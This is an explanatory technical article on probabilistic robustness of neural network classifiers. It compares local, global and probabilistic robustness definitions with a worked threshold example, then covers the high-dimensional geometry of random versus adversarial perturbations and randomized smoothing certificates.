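# Probabilistic robustness of neural networks: guarantees for most inputs and most perturbations

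## What it means for a classifier to be robust at one input, at all inputs and at most inputs

A classifier is a program that gives an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, one label from a fixed list. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable values. Training tunes these values until the outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples. A classifier is robust if small changes to an input do not change the label it gives. Neural networks often lack this property. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that leading image classifiers gave a picture a different label after changes too slight for a person to notice, and other researchers have since found the same weakness in networks for language and speech.

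Probabilistic robustness is a weaker form of robustness. It requires a classifier to keep its label under most small changes, or for most inputs, rather than all of them, and a stated probability defines "most". Researchers have proposed several versions, which can give very different numbers for the same classifier.

### Inputs, perturbations and a threshold at 0.5

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), which makes it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to the input x to produce x + δ. An attacker may choose it, or it may come from noise. A norm measures the size of such a list. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The norm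 ball of radius r around x is the set of points x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most r.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that a claim of robustness to small changes has no meaning until "small" is given a measure. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, often use the L∞ norm with r = 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255.

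The worked example has one dimension. Its classifier h gives the label 1 when x is at least 0.5, and the label 0 otherwise. Inputs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and perturbations are uniformly distributed from −0.1 to 0.1, so r = 0.1. A perturbation can move an input below 0 or above 1, where the same rule applies. We assume that h labels every unperturbed input correctly.

### One input, then all of them

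Local robustness concerns one chosen input x₀:

for every x′: if ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ r, then h(x′) = h(x₀).

The threshold classifier is locally robust at 0.3, since every point from 0.2 to 0.4 has label 0. It is not robust at 0.45, because 0.52 lies within the ball around 0.45 and has label 1, which makes 0.52 an adversarial example for 0.45.

Global robustness has no chosen input:

for every x and every x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then h(x) = h(x′).

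The points 0.49 and 0.51 violate this formula. Shrinking the radius doesn't help, because 0.4999 and 0.5001 also have different labels. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) notes that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy the formula, because points on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. If we move from an input with label 0 to an input with label 1 in steps shorter than r, two consecutive points must have different labels. This argument requires an input space without gaps. If inputs fall into separate groups more than r apart, the formula can hold.

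The two formulas also differ in how much evidence it takes to refute them, which can be described in terms from software verification. A trace is the record of one run of a program. For a neural network, it is the sequence of values that pass through the layers, and the input alone determines it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a safety property as one that rules out some "bad thing" that an observer can detect in a finite stretch of one trace and that no later event can undo. A k-safety property generalises this to bad things that involve at most k traces.

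Local robustness at 0.45 is a safety property because a single run can refute it. The label of 0.45, once computed as 0, is a fixed part of the specification, so a run on any nearby input that ends in label 1 is a violation. Global robustness has no such reference label. A run on 0.49 that ends in 0 and a run on 0.51 that ends in 1 violate it only when taken together. Global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property, as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) classify it in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction.

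The fixed label matters here, not the small size of the region. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, gives an example that shows the difference. A function is k-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most k times the distance between their inputs. If this is required only inside a small ball around x₀, the condition is local, but both points can still move within the ball, so a violation again takes two runs to show.

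To prove a 2-safety property, verifiers usually rely on self-composition. They set two copies of the network side by side, treat the pair (x, x′) as one long input, and prove an ordinary safety property of the doubled network. Clarkson and Schneider showed that k copies suffice for any k-safety property, but the method takes a lot of computation. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers of 2017 could not check global robustness, but later ones could. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues reported that verifiers of local robustness could handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier verifier for their version of global robustness could handle 15. Their tool, TwoSafe, can handle 500 neurons in a wide network, or six layers of 50.

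### The 2019 argument for a middle definition

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected to both formulas. They argued that local robustness is too weak because it guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody has examined, and there is no principled way to choose which inputs to examine. A proof that h is robust at 0.3 doesn't show whether it is robust at 0.45. They also thought local robustness was too strong for a network that faces no attacker, because one failing point anywhere in the ball violates it, however unlikely that point is to occur.

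Global robustness covers the unexamined inputs, but most practical networks are likely to violate it, and checking it is computationally intractable. Mangal and colleagues later gave a reason to expect such violations, using a global Lipschitz bound as their example. Training searches for a network with a low loss on the data and does not enforce a bound over the whole input space. Adding the bound to the loss complicates the loss so much that the usual gradient-based search becomes ineffective.

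Their middle way uses a probability distribution to describe the process in the world that produces real inputs. If no adversary is at work, the network's behavior on inputs likely to occur is what matters. One can then replace "all pairs of close inputs" with "a randomly drawn pair of close inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε".

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) makes a related argument based on risk, using the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to never err under any perturbation, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. A verifier that returns "not robust" is little help, since it gives the same answer whether one perturbation in two causes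 an error or one in a billion. With a probability of failure, the manufacturer can compare the risk with the level it is prepared to accept.

Both arguments rest on premises that can fail. One is that somebody knows the distribution, at least roughly. Mangal, Nori and Orso concede that it will usually be unknown, and suggest proving the property for a standard distribution instead. This still gives useful information about the network, but it proves a different claim from the one a user wants. The other premise is that there is no attacker. An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random, and can find them even if their total probability is tiny. Mangal, Nori and Orso therefore offer the definition only for non-adversarial settings.

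Global robustness can also be relaxed in a way that still covers all inputs. A classifier's output usually includes a confidence, which tends to be low near a decision boundary. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues therefore required only that whenever an input has confidence above some threshold, every input within r of it has the same label. Two years later they found this still too strict for some networks that seemed secure, and proposed a symmetric version in which two inputs within r of each other must have the same label only if both have high confidence.

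Suppose the threshold classifier's confidence is high exactly when x lies more than 0.05 from the boundary. The original condition fails, since 0.56 has high confidence and 0.49, which is 0.07 away, has the other label. The symmetric condition holds, because two confident inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are always more than 0.1 apart. To satisfy the original condition, confidence would have to stay low out to 0.1 on each side. Neither condition guarantees anything for low-confidence inputs, so the surrounding system needs another way to handle them, such as passing them to a person. Neither condition measures how often that happens, which depends on the inputs the system receives.

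### Which inputs, and which perturbations?

The probabilistic definitions differ in which inputs they cover and which perturbations of each input. The table compares them with the worst-case definitions and gives each definition's value for the threshold classifier.

| Definition | Inputs | Perturbations | Threshold classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | one | all | holds at 0.3, fails at 0.45 |
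| Global robustness | all | all | fails |
| Local probabilistic robustness | one | a random one | 100% at 0.3, 75% at 0.45 |
| Robust accuracy | share of inputs | all | 80% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.1 | share of inputs | at least 90% | 84% |
| Total statistical robustness | average | average | 95% |
| Agreement of random close pairs | random pair within r | none separately | about 94.7% |

**Local probabilistic robustness** keeps the single input and draws the perturbation at random:

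PR(x) = Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) = h(x) ].

Webb and colleagues work with the complement of PR(x), the probability of a violation. In the example, let t be the distance from x to 0.5. If t is more than 0.1, no perturbation reaches the boundary, so PR(x) = 1. If t is smaller, the label flips when the perturbation points towards the boundary and is longer than t. These perturbations fill a length of 0.1 − t out of a total of 0.2, so the probability of a violation is (0.1 − t)/0.2. This is 25% at x = 0.45, where t = 0.05, and 50% on the boundary.

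Webb and colleagues equate a failure probability of exactly zero with the classical notion of a verified network. The two are almost equivalent, but a failure probability of zero does not rule out failures at isolated points. At x = 0.4, for example, only a perturbation of exactly +0.1 changes the label. That perturbation has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so the failure probability is zero even though local robustness fails.

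**Most inputs with all perturbations.** Here the perturbations go back to the worst case and the randomness moves to the inputs:

Pr over x [ h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r ].

When measured against the correct label, this is the robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy, that most papers on adversarial attacks aim to report. In the example, an input passes if it lies at least 0.1 from the boundary. Inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 fail, and the other 80% pass. The classifier fails global robustness at every radius, but it scores fairly well on this measure because only a minority of inputs are close to the boundary.

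**Most inputs with most perturbations.** Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, introduced a tolerance ρ, the share of perturbations that may go wrong before an input counts as a failure. Their score, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of inputs that stay within it:

ProbAcc(ρ) = Pr over (x, y) [ Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ ],

where y is the correct label of x. At ρ = 0.1 an input of the threshold classifier passes if (0.1 − t)/0.2 ≤ 0.1, that is, if t ≥ 0.08. The excluded interval now runs from 0.42 to 0.58, with length 0.16, and 84% of inputs pass. For any ρ up to one half the score is 0.8 + 0.4ρ, so it slides down to the worst-case figure of 80% as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

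Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, dropped the pass mark and averaged failures over both the perturbations and the whole input distribution. Their total statistical robustness metric amounts to the ordinary error rate on randomly perturbed inputs. For the threshold classifier, the failure probability falls linearly from 50% at the boundary to zero at distance 0.1, so it averages 25% over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. That interval holds 20% of the inputs, so the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the average success rate is 95%.

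An average does not show how failures are spread across inputs. A score of 95% could come from a classifier that fails on every perturbation of 5% of its inputs, or from one that fails on 5% of the perturbations of every input. At ρ = 0.01, ProbAcc is 95% for the first classifier and 0% for the second. At ρ = 0.1, it is 95% for the first and 100% for the second. The average does bound the share of inputs that miss the tolerance. If the mean failure probability is p, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction p/ρ of inputs have a failure probability above ρ. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, up to half of all inputs could miss the tolerance. In the threshold example, the actual share is 16%.

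Worst-case scores can also mislead, because the right score depends on where the perturbations come from. Wang and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of images but often be fooled by ordinary noise on the other 20%. Another might withstand 95% of random perturbations overall but be worst-case robust on far fewer images. The first network has the higher robust accuracy. But if noise fools it half the time on the weaker 20% of images, it misdiagnoses 10% of noisy images, compared with 5% for the second network. The second is then the better choice for a hospital without attackers.

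The threshold classifier's figures of 80%, 84% and 95% are close together only because it works in one dimension. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without trying to make it robust, then measured it with r = 8/255 and uniform perturbations. It labelled 94.38% of clean test images correctly, and its average accuracy over 100 random perturbations of each image was 91.31%. ProbAcc was 86.35% at ρ = 0.1, 84.20% at ρ = 0.05 and 79.17% at ρ = 0.01. Accuracy against a search for the worst perturbation was 1.25%, and the true robust accuracy is at most that, since a search can miss failures. So for nearly four images in five, fewer than about one random perturbation in a hundred caused an error, but for almost all images a search could find one that did.

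Most studies have measured robustness one input at a time. Of the fifteen entries in the table of evaluation methods in the survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), ten estimate local probabilistic robustness and two estimate the average over inputs and perturbations. The remaining entries include summaries of the worst tail of the loss, which serve mainly as training objectives.

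### Unchanged, or correct?

Some of these formulas compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the network's prediction on the original input, h(x), and others compare it with the correct label y. Wang and colleagues separate three meanings of "adversarial example" that papers often leave implicit. A perturbed input may count as adversarial because its prediction differs from the prediction on the original input, from the original's correct label, or from its own correct label, which the perturbation may have changed.

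The threshold classifier is right about every unperturbed input, so a changed prediction is also a mismatch with the original label, and both occur 5% of the time. Error in the third sense never occurs if the true boundary is also at 0.5, because a perturbation that moves an input from 0.45 to 0.52 also changes its correct label to 1. Researchers seldom use this third sense because they rarely have labels for perturbed inputs. They assume that r is small enough for the correct label to stay the same, which is reasonable for faint noise on a photograph but false for any input right beside a true boundary.

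The first two meanings can differ when a classifier errs. One that outputs 0 for every input is perfectly robust in the sense of unchanged predictions, but in the example it would be wrong half the time. *Lipschitz Thinking* similarly notes that certificates establish that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose the correct label for their average, whereas Zhao restates the same metric with the network's own prediction. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the correct label in their formula for local probabilistic robustness but describe the quantity in words as the probability of an unchanged prediction. The two readings agree when the network is right about the unperturbed input but can differ completely when it is wrong, so a figure such as "95% robust" needs its reference label stated.

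A robustness score also needs its input and perturbation distributions stated, because changing either can change the score of the same classifier. Suppose every perturbation of the threshold classifier's input has size exactly 0.1, with either sign equally likely. The prediction for an input within 0.1 of the boundary then changes half the time, the average drops from 95% to 90%, and ProbAcc at ρ = 0.1 drops from 84% to 80%. Changing the input distribution instead has a larger effect. If all inputs lie more than 0.1 from the boundary, every score based on perturbing them is 100%, although the classifier is still not globally robust. If they are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, no input is robust to all perturbations, none meets the tolerance of 0.1, and the average is 62.5%.

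Wang and colleagues argue that an exact model of the noise a network will encounter is usually unavailable, so the perturbation distribution should reflect the kinds of perturbation one wants the network to withstand. This is sensible for comparing networks, but harder to justify when the resulting number is meant to predict failures.

### Random pairs of close inputs

The definition that Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed in 2019 fits neither column of the table neatly, because it has no separate perturbation. Both points come independently from the input distribution D, and the definition considers only those pairs that happen to lie close together:

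Pr over x, x′ from D [ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here f is the network's numerical output before it is converted to a label, k is the Lipschitz constant, and ε is the share of close pairs allowed to violate the bound. Mangal and colleagues named this property probabilistic Lipschitzness in their follow-up. They note that with ε = 0 and an unlimited radius, it becomes the ordinary requirement that f be k-Lipschitz.

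A version with labels is easy to compute for the threshold classifier. All pairs (x, x′) form a unit square. The pairs more than 0.1 apart fill two triangles with a combined area of 0.9² = 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for the close pairs. A close pair disagrees if one point lies below 0.5 and the other at or above it. These pairs fill two small triangles with sides of 0.1 and a combined area of 0.01. About 5.3% of close pairs (0.01/0.19) therefore disagree, and about 94.7% agree. This is slightly below the 95% from random perturbations because both points must lie between 0 and 1. Inputs near the ends of the interval have fewer possible partners, so the agreeing pairs there make up a slightly smaller share of the total.

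The 94.7% is the share of close pairs with equal labels, whereas the 2019 definition uses a Lipschitz bound. Mangal, Nori and Orso say that their definition does not apply to discrete outputs, and suggest using the network's class probabilities instead. Using probabilities instead of labels can change whether a network counts as robust. For example, a network could output the score f(x) = x and assign label 1 to scores of at least 0.5. Its outputs are exactly as far apart as its inputs, so it satisfies the definition with k = 1 and ε = 0. Yet 5.3% of close pairs still get different labels, because their scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

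Sampling close pairs also becomes harder as the dimension increases. In the example, 19% of random pairs are close. For inputs uniform on a ten-dimensional cube, with the L∞ norm and the same radius, the share is 0.19 to the tenth power, about 6 in 100 million. Two photographs taken independently will almost never lie within 8/255 of each other. The condition then applies to only a tiny fraction of all pairs, concentrated where inputs are dense. Plain sampling would hardly ever produce such a pair, so a checking algorithm has to look for the failing regions another way.

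Mangal, Nori and Orso classify their property as a hyperproperty, Clarkson and Schneider's term for a property of a whole set of traces, and check it by self-composition. The classification fits the inequality inside the brackets, which compares two runs just as global robustness does, but the probability in front of it changes what is needed to refute the property. One close pair that breaks the bound refutes global robustness, while even a thousand such pairs do not refute the probabilistic property if D is continuous, because together they have probability zero. Another network could give exactly the same outputs on those inputs and be constant outside a tiny neighbourhood of each one. With small enough neighbourhoods, its share of bad pairs falls below any ε greater than zero, so it would satisfy the property despite producing the same test results.

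Clarkson and Schneider analyse a similar policy, that a system's mean response time over all its runs stays within one second. However slow the runs seen so far, enough quick ones could still bring the mean down. They call this kind of property hyperliveness, meaning that any finite observation could have come from a system that complies. A cap on the response time of each run is instead a safety property, which one slow run refutes. Probabilistic Lipschitzness is also a hyperliveness property when D is continuous and ε is above zero, as are the other scores in the table that involve a probability, when the distribution behind it is continuous.

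This argument depends on continuity. Clarkson and Schneider show that one security policy stated in probabilities is a safety hyperproperty when the system has finitely many states, but may not be one when it has infinitely many. Digital images are also finite in number, so if a tester knew D exactly and had collected failing pairs that made up more than a share ε of the probability of all close pairs, those pairs would refute the claim. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels, so no tester will collect enough pairs unless D puts most of its weight on a few images. In practice, the evidence has to come from proofs that cover whole regions of inputs, or from random samples, which can make a high failure probability very implausible but cannot exclude it.

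## Theory: how close an error can lie when most perturbations are harmless

Most images in the CIFAR-10 test by Robey and colleagues withstood at least 99% of random perturbations, yet a search found a damaging one for almost every image. Simple geometry explains much of this gap. A random perturbation spreads its length over thousands of dimensions, so it hardly moves the image towards any one boundary, whereas an attacker can use the full length to move the image straight towards one.

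### A flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an input x is flat and lies at distance t, and the perturbation δ is uniformly distributed in a Euclidean ball of radius r. Let u be the component of δ directly toward the boundary. The label changes when u is larger than t. The perturbations that change the label fill a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a ball, and the failure probability is the cap's share of the ball's volume. Setting this share equal to the tolerance ρ gives the smallest t at which x still passes.

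The squared length of δ is the sum of d squared components and is at most r². No direction is special, so each squared component averages at most r²/d (the exact figure is r²/(d + 2)). For large d, u closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation r/√d. Hence

ρ ≈ 1 − Φ(t√d / r), which gives t ≈ r·z/√d.

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a, and z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability ρ.

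A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55.4. At ρ = 1%, z is 2.33 and the boundary can lie at 4.2% of the radius. At ρ = one in a billion, z is 6.0 and the boundary can lie at 10.8%. Making failures ten million times rarer therefore multiplies the distance by only about 2.6. The table gives t as a percentage of r for several input sizes.

| Dimensions | ρ = 10% | ρ = 1% | ρ = one in a billion |
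|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the threshold classifier) | 80% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 784 (greyscale, 28 by 28) | 4.6% | 8.3% | 21% |
| 3,072 (colour, 32 by 32) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| 150,528 (colour, 224 by 224) | 0.33% | 0.60% | 1.5% |

Passing a strict tolerance on failure probability is nearly the same as being locally robust in one dimension, but not in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat decision boundary halfway between the center of the ball and its edge gives a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴, which no feasible amount of sampling could distinguish from zero.

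### Other norms and other kinds of noise

Under the L∞ norm, every colour value may change by up to r. Let w be a vector perpendicular to the flat boundary, with one entry for each colour value. An attacker who shifts every value by t, each in the more harmful direction, moves the score by t times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of w. Under uniform random noise the shifts mostly cancel, and the score moves with a standard deviation of only r‖w‖₂/√3. The same steps as before then give

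t ≈ r·z·‖w‖₂ / (√3·‖w‖₁).

If w points in a random direction, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂, which is about 44 times for a CIFAR-10 image. At ρ = 1%, the nearest error can then lie at 3% of the radius r, or about a quarter of one colour step when r = 8/255.

These numbers fit what Robey and colleagues measured. A flat boundary of this kind would lie beyond the full radius only if z were at least about 77, and at that level a random perturbation would never cause an error in practice.

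The gap between random and worst-case perturbations nearly disappears for a classifier that depends on a single colour value. The problem is then one-dimensional, so if at most 1% of perturbations cause errors, the boundary is at least 98% of the radius away. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved a general version of this relation for every Lp norm, up to constants. For p above 1 and a typical w, the radius at which random noise starts to cause errors is of order √d times the distance to the boundary. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19, a large image network, quite accurately.

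Their formula for Gaussian noise also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. It depends on how much of the noise falls along w. They tested this on 30,000 photographs by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. The prediction roughly held, but photographs with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than the upper bound allowed, probably because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise did not fall in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

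### Curved boundaries

Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, ρ implies almost nothing about the distance to the nearest error. Suppose a network errs only inside a ball of radius r/100 that touches x. In 3,072 dimensions this ball holds about 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ of the allowed ball's volume, so the failure probability is practically zero although an error lies right beside the input. The nearest error can also be far away if the network errs only in the outermost shell of the allowed ball. A shell r/300,000 thick already holds 1% of the volume, so at ρ = 1% the nearest error can lie almost at the full radius.

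Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d relation still holds when the boundary is slightly curved. They compared t with the distance in a random direction at which the label changes. Their proof requires that, at every point on the boundary, a large ball can touch it from each side without crossing it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of these balls must exceed 15,000 times t, and a further constant makes the condition stricter. This is hard to check for a real network, so they instead drew two-dimensional slices, which showed little curvature except where the boundaries of different classes meet, and tested the √d prediction directly.

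In the test, an attacker could search freely inside a random subspace with m of the d dimensions. The theory predicts that this attacker needs a perturbation of length t·√(d/m). Across four networks, and for m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one. A perturbation of that length may still be invisible on a large photograph, whereas purely random noise has to be nearly 400 times as long as the worst-case perturbation. A good score under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to noise that is even slightly adversarial.

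### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and its length is nearly always close to σ√d. Putting r = σ√d into the formula for the ball gives t = σz, which is exact for a flat boundary and Gaussian noise. If a network errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would lie 0.23 from the image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from it.

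They tested this on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For most images, the distance to this error was close to what the formula for a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

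For individual images, the nearest error can be much closer than a flat boundary would predict. In one ImageNet example, noise at σ = 0.08 caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors.

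The word "consequence" in the title is only partly justified. Ford and colleagues rely on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which assumes nothing about the network. If errors make up a share μ < 1/2 of the noise distribution, at least half of all noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. In the example of the outer shell, noisy images lie close to errors while the clean image is far from all of them. For clean images, the link between errors in noise and nearby errors has only been observed empirically, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. A network adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations but did worse than an ordinary one in strong Gaussian noise (78.2% correct against 96.9%). It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or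 white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

The regularity was still useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, such as compressing the image before classifying it. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have given reason to doubt them all.

Later measurements support treating the boundary as flat in random directions, but less so in the directions an attacker would choose. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then the nearest at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and the boundary also stayed close between them. It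 was clearly more curved within the subspaces spanned by these adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images.

An error region can take up little of the allowed ball's volume without being small or isolated. Behind a flat boundary, the region extends without limit, and it takes up little of the ball only because the space has many dimensions. This bears on the tolerance ρ, which Robey and colleagues motivate with earlier work that attributes adversarial examples to regions of small volume that a learner might reasonably ignore.

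Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but in the region a network assigns to a class rather than in the input space. They call the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the network is confident, then compute how many directions the samples' variance spreads over. This number was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 10 to 20, depending on the method, for natural images of one class. If a class region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to it.

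Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional class regions, although even the best still had about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues see this explanation as more useful than theories like Ford's, because training can change the dimension of a class region but not that of the input. Their evidence is a correlation. They also report that high-dimensional regions lie closer to random images, but this evidence is weaker, because a search that starts from noise and stops after a short step returns samples that are almost pure noise, which has nearly full dimension. A short distance therefore automatically produces a high measured dimension. The correlation with accuracy under attack doesn't have this problem, since that accuracy comes from a separate test. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have no agreed explanation of adversarial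 examples.

### Randomized smoothing turns a noise probability into a worst-case guarantee

A noise probability can support a guarantee against every small perturbation, but only for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, by a vote:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

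Suppose f gives the winning class to x + ε with probability p, where p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof is based on the f that makes g easiest to fool. For a fixed perturbation δ, moving the input from x to x + δ shifts the noise distribution by δ, which can lower the probability of the winning class. Among all classifiers that give this class probability p around x, the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ lowers it most. (This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test for telling two distributions apart.) For that classifier the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R = σΦ⁻¹(p). No other f lowers it further, so g keeps its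 label for every such δ. The bound is the best possible, because when f is the flat classifier, the label of g changes just beyond R.

For the threshold classifier at x = 0.3 with σ = 0.1, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. The formula gives R = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at 0.5. For a linear classifier, g and f are identical.

R is the same expression as Ford's distance, with p = 1 − μ. Ford's distance estimates how far away the nearest error of the original network f lies if the boundary is flat, whereas R is a distance within which the label of the vote g cannot change, whatever the shape of f's boundary. The guarantee does not transfer to f, which can fail right beside x while the vote barely changes, as in the earlier example of a tiny error region that touches x. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length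 of 13.9, and the guaranteed radius of 0.58 is 4.2% of that, the same proportion as for the spherical cap.

Whether g's stable label is also correct depends on f. An ordinary network often misclassifies very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them. On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee that covered this radius. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

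### Where statistical confidence enters

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draws 100,000 new copies to compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it substitutes the bound for p in the formula for R. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 98.9%, which gives a radius of 0.57 instead of the 0.58 that p = 99% would give.

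The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky set of noise samples leads to a radius that is too large, not the share of perturbations that may succeed. No perturbation within R changes g's label if the lower bound is true, but the stated radius may be wrong if the bound is false. Each input has its own 0.1% risk, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten could have a false certificate on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling the radius without raising σ would take over 400 trillion copies. Large radii therefore need a large σ, which destroys detail in the image and lowers accuracy.

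In practice, g also has to estimate its vote from samples, so an attacker can look for a perturbation within R that makes the vote nearly even. The program would then abstain even though the true majority has not changed. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and no attacker, the program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

The guarantee depends on f only through p, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "black-box". It therefore works for networks far too large for verifiers that analyse the layers. However, it covers only an L2 ball. On a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the L∞ ball with r = 8/255 are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the centre, so an L2 radius of 0.58 covers L∞ changes of only up to about 2.7 colour steps.

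Other noise distributions give guarantees in other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method it lists. It also reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a true lower bound on p, so such an approximation can support their guarantee only if the bound accounts for its error.

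## Theory: whether robustness to most perturbations is easier to learn

Most random perturbations are harmless even to networks that nobody trained to be robust, so a classifier might become robust to most perturbations with little loss of accuracy and few extra training examples. Robey and colleagues proved a theorem in support of each claim, but both theorems are narrower than the introduction to their paper suggests. Later work found sets of classifiers for which the usual way of learning still fails when the classifier only has to be robust to most perturbations.

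### The accuracy cost in a two-class problem

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in one class are normally distributed around a point μ and inputs in the other around −μ, both with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius r, where r is smaller than the length of μ. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier for clean inputs has a flat boundary midway between the centres and errs with probability Φ(−‖μ‖).

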